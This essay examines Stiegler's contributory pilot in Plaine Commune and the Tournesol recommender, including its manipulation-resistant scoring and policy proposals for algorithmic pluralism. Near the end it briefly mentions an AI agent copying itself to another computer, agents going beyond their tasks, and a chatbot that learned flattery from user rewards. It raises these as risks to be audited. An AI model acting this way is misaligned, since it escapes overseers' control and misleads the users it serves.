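About 430,000 people live in Plaine Commune, and they speak more than 140 languages. According to IRI (2017), Emmanuel Macron, then a minister, and two colleagues asked Plaine Commune's president, Patrick Braouezec, on 5 May 2016 to run a pilot of a "contributory learning territory" with IRI. IRI (2019) lists Ars Industrialis, a regional humanities centre, and two large companies, Orange and Dassault Systèmes, as partners.

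Money was short from the start. Makery's *For a "disruption, European style"* (2016) reports that the organisers needed €300,000 to begin their research, and that Braouezec did not know whether they would get it. The research ministry then temporarily funded a team of prospective doctoral students, but IRI (2018) says their theses received no public money. In 2019 Plaine Commune applied unsuccessfully to a state investment programme, because it had not committed enough of its own money or raised enough from others.

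At about that time Stiegler put the annual budget at €700,000, or roughly €1.60 per inhabitant. He said only a few dozen people were involved and that he had asked for ten years to get results, a period that is now almost over.

He also needed Parliament to pass a law before anyone could receive the contributory income, the programme's central measure. IRI's report on 2025 still describes the income as something participants *should* be able to claim under a future experimental law, so the measure remains untested.

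Stiegler planned work in six areas: early childhood, food, building, recycling, energy and vehicle repair. The work on early childhood lasted longest. For vehicle repair, he wanted street mechanics in Saint-Denis, many of them from Senegal, to convert petrol cars to electric ones and train young people to do the same. The plan illustrates his approach because it started from a skill that people already had and that the coming ban on combustion engines in Greater Paris would make less useful. But no such training academy appears among IRI's projects for 2025.

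### A clinic where nobody knows the answer

Marie-Claude Bossière, a child psychiatrist in Saint-Denis, noticed that more and more of her toddler patients had autism diagnoses she doubted. Their mothers were often exhausted and alone, and gave them smartphones to keep them quiet. Some used a phone to get a baby to breastfeed. When mothers in this situation swapped babies, Bossière's team saw some of the children start to communicate with the other woman.

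IRI and Bossière set up a "contributory clinic" at a public mother-and-child health centre in 2017–18. Researchers held a seminar on questions such as "What is a baby?" and "What is a smartphone?" They then discussed the seminar with nurses and parents, who received the video and the readings, including Winnicott on mothers and babies and Bateson on Alcoholics Anonymous. Stiegler's principle was that nobody knows, so everybody does research. He said this worked better than expected because people like not being taken for idiots.

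Bossière's observations are a hypothesis, not evidence that phones cause these symptoms. ELFE, a large French study that IRI cites, found that two-year-olds who spent more time on screens later had more problems with sleep, learning and attention. But parents may give a phone more often to a child who is already hard to soothe, and poverty could contribute to both the screen time and the problems.

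Between 2022 and 2025, IRI and the city of Saint-Denis turned the clinic's work into a course of nine sessions, with money from the government's agency against drugs and addiction. It reached 89 people (55 professionals and 34 parents). Beforehand, 65% of the health professionals and 80% of the families said they did not know enough to deal with the issue. Afterwards, 90% of all participants said they were well enough equipped. They also reported less screen time and more consistent rules at home.

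These results are self-reported. IRI mentions no comparison group and no independent measurement of the children's screen time or speech. Participants who gave their time to nine sessions may also be reluctant to say that they learned little. So the programme reached a small number of people who valued it, but nobody has evaluated whether it helped their children.

Local doctors, a hospital and the city are now preparing a proper evaluation, EPURE, with IRI as a partner. It is meant to involve 290 families with children under three who spend too much time on screens. Each family will watch a video and attend two workshops, and the researchers want to find out whether this reduces the children's screen exposure. When IRI wrote its report on 2025, it was still finalising its agreement with the hospital.

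Meanwhile, the government banned screens for children under three in all childcare settings from July 2025. IRI thinks this confirms that it was right to work on the problem. The ban shows that officials shared IRI's concern, but it is a very different remedy because it doesn't require parents to learn anything. It also doesn't cover what happens at home, which was the clinic's main concern.

By Stiegler's criterion, the best outcome is probably En Veille, an association that parents from the course founded with professionals and researchers. Its members now hold workshops and parents' cafés in French, Arabic and English. These parents are passing on what they learned, which is what Stiegler meant by a circuit of knowledge. They have continued after the course ended, although they still depend on other institutions for much of their work.

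### Kitchens, a video game and a currency

In another project, secondary-school pupils used a free game similar to Minecraft to redesign their neighbourhoods. They first discussed images they liked from films, comics and games, then laid out a plan on a board over an aerial photograph and built it on screen. Architects and local officials attended the presentations. Pupils in La Courneuve proposed a "fairy-tale park", among other things. IRI describes the method in detail but doesn't say how many of the pupils' ideas were built.

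IRI came closest to paying a contributory income with the ECO, a local currency. Members could earn 10 ecos for having an appliance repaired, 7 for joining a litter collection and 5 for taking part in a series of neighbourhood cooking sessions. The currency had 650 individual and 105 professional members. They made about 50 payments a week, averaging 10.75 ecos, for a weekly total of roughly 540 ecos in an area the size of a large city.

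The kitchens did better when judged by their own aims. Starting in January 2024, 128 people took part in 22 sessions and cooked almost 1,000 portions for between €0.70 and €2 each. They shared recipes and spent 8,000 ecos on ingredients from local suppliers.

Then the money from the 2024 Olympic legacy ran out. The committee that ran the currency held its last general meeting in June 2025 and went into liquidation that December. IRI concluded that it should spend less on the currency and more on the workshops, and that such a project needs secure long-term funding. It also noted that, under current law, paying participants properly would require employment contracts.

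Stiegler's programme showed that residents of a poor suburb will study, teach and cook together if somebody organises it, but it did not test whether an economy could run this way. A payment of five ecos for a series of cooking sessions is too small to free anyone from needing a job, so even a perfect evaluation of the currency would have shown little about the income.

### Two videos and a slider

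Tournesol works on a larger scale, because people can take part from anywhere. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who makes science videos, founded it with friends. He told VentureBeat (*Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*) that it came out of five years of discussing the safety and ethics of large-scale algorithms with colleagues at EPFL, a university in Lausanne.

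A Tournesol user picks two YouTube videos and moves a slider to show which should be recommended more widely and by how much. The user can also compare them on nine optional criteria, such as reliability and whether they encourage better habits. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues explain in *Tournesol* (2021) that they chose comparisons because people use rating scales differently. For example, a strict mathematician might give a good lecture three stars, while a generous viewer gives a worse lecture five.

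Tournesol turns comparisons into scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is closely related to the ratings of chess players. In the original model, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. If video A leads video B by one point, the probability that a person prefers A is about 73%. Developers commonly use this original form to train chatbots on human preferences. People comparing two chatbot answers usually pick the one they prefer, whereas Tournesol's users judge what other people ought to see.

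Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, extended the model to sliders. On Tournesol, a slider position r runs from 0 (no preference) to 10 (the strongest preference for A). If a user has made only one comparison, the gap d between the two scores satisfies:

coth d − 1/d + 0.01d = r/10

Here coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, which approaches 1 as d grows. The term 0.01d comes from a mild assumption that scores lie near zero. If the user moves the slider halfway towards A (r = 5), the gap is about 1.7, so A gets 0.86 and B gets −0.86. If she moves it all the way, the gap is 10, and the scores are 5 and −5.

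Fageot and colleagues proved that, in such models, a video's score never falls because a user judges it more favourably, and that any single comparison can change the scores by only a limited amount. This limit matters on a website, where people often click on the wrong thing.

### Eight admirers and a saboteur

Tournesol next has to combine the scores of different users, some of whom may be trying to manipulate the result. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe how it does this. After putting users' scores on a common scale, the algorithm lets each person pull a video's global score towards her own with a fixed force, however far away her own score is. Another force pulls the global score back towards zero. In a simplified version, which ignores uncertainty about the scores, the result is:

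global score = 0.1 × (votes above it − votes below it)

This holds until the global score reaches one of the users' own scores. Suppose eight people each give a video a score of 2. The global score is 0.1 × 8, or 0.8. A saboteur then gives it −1,000. With an ordinary average, the score would fall from 2 to about −109. Here it falls from 0.8 to 0.7, as it would if he had given −1.

Tournesol's actual settings favour videos that almost everybody approves of over those that half the users love and half hate. It aims for the 20th percentile of users' scores rather than the median, so someone who rates a video below its global score has four times as much influence as someone who rates it above. The eight admirers then count as only two votes and produce a score of 0.2. One saboteur reduces it to 0.1, and a second reduces it to zero. The rule that protects users from divisive videos also makes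 it easier for a few hostile people to drive down a good video's score.

Who gets a vote therefore matters. Tournesol gives full trust to people with e-mail addresses that are hard to obtain in bulk, such as those of the World Health Organization, but not to people with ordinary free addresses. Trusted users can vouch for others. A trusted user who vouches for fake accounts can add at most four votes' worth of trust, however many accounts she creates.

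People whom nobody has vouched for still get a small vote. If 30 fully trusted users have publicly compared a video, all the unverified accounts together get at most five extra votes (two, plus a tenth of 30), even if they include a thousand fake ones.

By September 2024, more than 10,000 active Tournesol users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. Each user had made about 19 comparisons on average, and each video had appeared in about eleven. YouTube has billions of videos, and people were already watching a billion hours of them a day in 2019, so Tournesol covers a tiny part of what people watch there.

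The small numbers also affect the quality of the scores. Under the 20th-percentile rule, a video needs 40 enthusiastic users with a full vote, and no critics, to reach a global score of 1, which the website would display as 71 out of 100. This caution is sensible, but it means an excellent video on an obscure subject may never score well.

Hoang and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users, some of them malicious, and found that it could still recover much of the honest users' judgement. They report that several active users liked the new version, but they had not surveyed users systematically. Like the clinic in Saint-Denis, Tournesol has no published evaluation of what it does for people. An experiment could assign some viewers its recommendations and others YouTube's, and test what each group had learned after a few months.

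### Where the two circles meet

In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), Alombert names Wikipedia and Tournesol as examples of "contributory and hermeneutic" technologies. She means that users help produce the result, and that the technology leaves room for judgement, different interpretations and debate. She contrasts Tournesol with recommendation systems that serve a company's financial interests or a party's electoral interests.

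The first half of her description fits Tournesol well, but the second half fits Wikipedia better, because its editors give reasons on a public discussion page and can change one another's minds. Tournesol users move a slider and don't have to explain why, so two people who rate a video on nuclear power in opposite ways will affect its score without learning what they disagree about. IRI's proposed network, which would use such a disagreement to start a debate, comes closer to Stiegler's idea.

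Hoang's work has a connection with AI safety. Tournesol's founding paper lists existential risk last among nineteen concerns about today's algorithms, citing Bostrom. He also co-wrote "On Monotonicity in AI Alignment" (2025). *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), a paper on combining comparisons with ratings, cites it. But most of his work on Tournesol concerns manipulated data and harmful recommendations rather than AI agents that escape control.

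Alombert's use of Hoang's work is a rare but limited link between Stiegler's followers and AI safety research. She calls Hoang a mathematician and cybersecurity specialist, and cites a book he co-wrote on algorithms. In the same article, she dismisses warnings about "digital minds" as mythology that distracts people from what industry is doing to language and thought. She and Hoang can agree about Tournesol without agreeing about superintelligence, because both want people other than platform owners to decide what algorithms promote.

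They also value human judgement for different reasons. Alombert wants people to exercise it so that they keep it, while Hoang and colleagues want to collect it because they argue that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on data that anyone can poison. They hope a large, secure database of judgements will underpin safe algorithms of every kind, including chatbots. But secure data would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode, in which ordinary users sincerely rewarded flattery.

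### A choice of recommenders

Anyone can open Tournesol's website, but YouTube does not have to offer Tournesol's recommendations to viewers. French supporters of *algorithmic pluralism* want to change this by law. In 2024 the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on the news media, called for people to have a real choice of algorithms. In March 2026 Alombert, who also supports the cause, discussed legal and technical tools for ensuring diversity in the recommendations of platforms such as YouTube, according to the Digital Writing Research Laboratory's *A discussion with Anne Alombert*.

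The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling the user, but the platform still designs that option. A stronger rule would make platforms accept outside recommenders, so that a viewer could choose one from Tournesol, a newspaper or a teachers' association within YouTube itself. The social network Bluesky already lets people subscribe to feeds built by other users.

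Such a rule would fit Stiegler's view that people adopt a technique by taking part in shaping it. It would not be enough by itself, because most people leave default settings alone, and some would choose a recommender that confirms everything they believe. Outside recommenders would also need data about videos and perhaps about viewers, which creates a privacy risk. Switching recommenders might also have a limited effect, because in the experiment on X, the accounts people had followed under one algorithm continued to influence them after they switched it off.

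### Is this only reform?

The philosopher Tom Bunyard has accused Stiegler of "technoreformism". The objection is that better technology and wiser policy cannot cure harms that come from the pursuit of profit, which Stiegler's programme leaves in place. Stiegler's choice of partners and his appeal to ministers lend this objection some support. In *Detox Politics*, a conversation with Moore, Stiegler also acknowledged that Ars Industrialis, which had 40,000 subscribers in 2005, had failed to achieve its ambitions for digital technology. He said this was because Facebook and smartphones arrived before it could build an alternative.

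But a programme won't necessarily fail because it is reformist. Public schools and unemployment insurance for artists are reforms, and both have lasted for generations in a capitalist country. In Plaine Commune, the programme lost its bid for state investment because it lacked committed money, and its currency collapsed when a public grant ended. Neither setback shows that capital blocked the programme, and a more radical one would also have needed money and organisers.

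The record supports a narrower criticism, that Stiegler's remedies depend on support from institutions that can easily do without them. A ministry can let a grant expire, and YouTube loses nothing by ignoring Tournesol. Both projects also rely on people with spare time, and those who most need help with a smartphone and a crying baby usually have the least. Stiegler recognised this problem and intended the contributory income to pay for that time, but he never managed to introduce that part.

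The lack of measurement is a bigger problem than the pilot's small size. Pilots are meant to be small, and 34 parents could be enough to start something useful, but a pilot justifies a larger programme only if someone measures its effects. Stiegler's team asked for ten years but began without the indicators it needed, and the first serious trial of the clinic's method is starting as those ten years end.

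### What an inspector can see

Neither project gives anyone power over the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A lab could train a chatbot on Tournesol's public data, but it does not have to. Parents' cafés and video ratings also would not stop an AI agent from copying itself to another computer.

Safety rules address this kind of danger more directly. Auditors can examine a company's tests before it releases a model, as METR did less formally when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. If companies must report incidents, outsiders can learn that an agent went beyond its task, and other companies can check whether their agents might do the same. Such rules apply to everyone who builds a certain kind of system, whether or not they sympathise with the aim. They also target the right organisations, since a handful of companies train the models that millions of people use.

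But an incident report requires an incident, and some harms have no date on which something went wrong. A phone that keeps a baby quiet for three hours a day is working as its maker intended, and so is a recommender that gradually makes everyone's viewing more alike. An auditor could look for such effects, but only if the rules covered users as well as models, and would have to follow people for years. The nurses at a local health centre see the same families again and again, so they are much better placed to notice them.

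Rules can also give local groups power they cannot get on their own. Parliament could fund the contributory income in one area for five years and require an independent evaluation from the first day. A law on recommenders could require YouTube to let viewers choose Tournesol, which even 10,000 volunteers could not force it to do. The volunteers would still have to compare videos, because the law would not make Tournesol's recommendations worth choosing.
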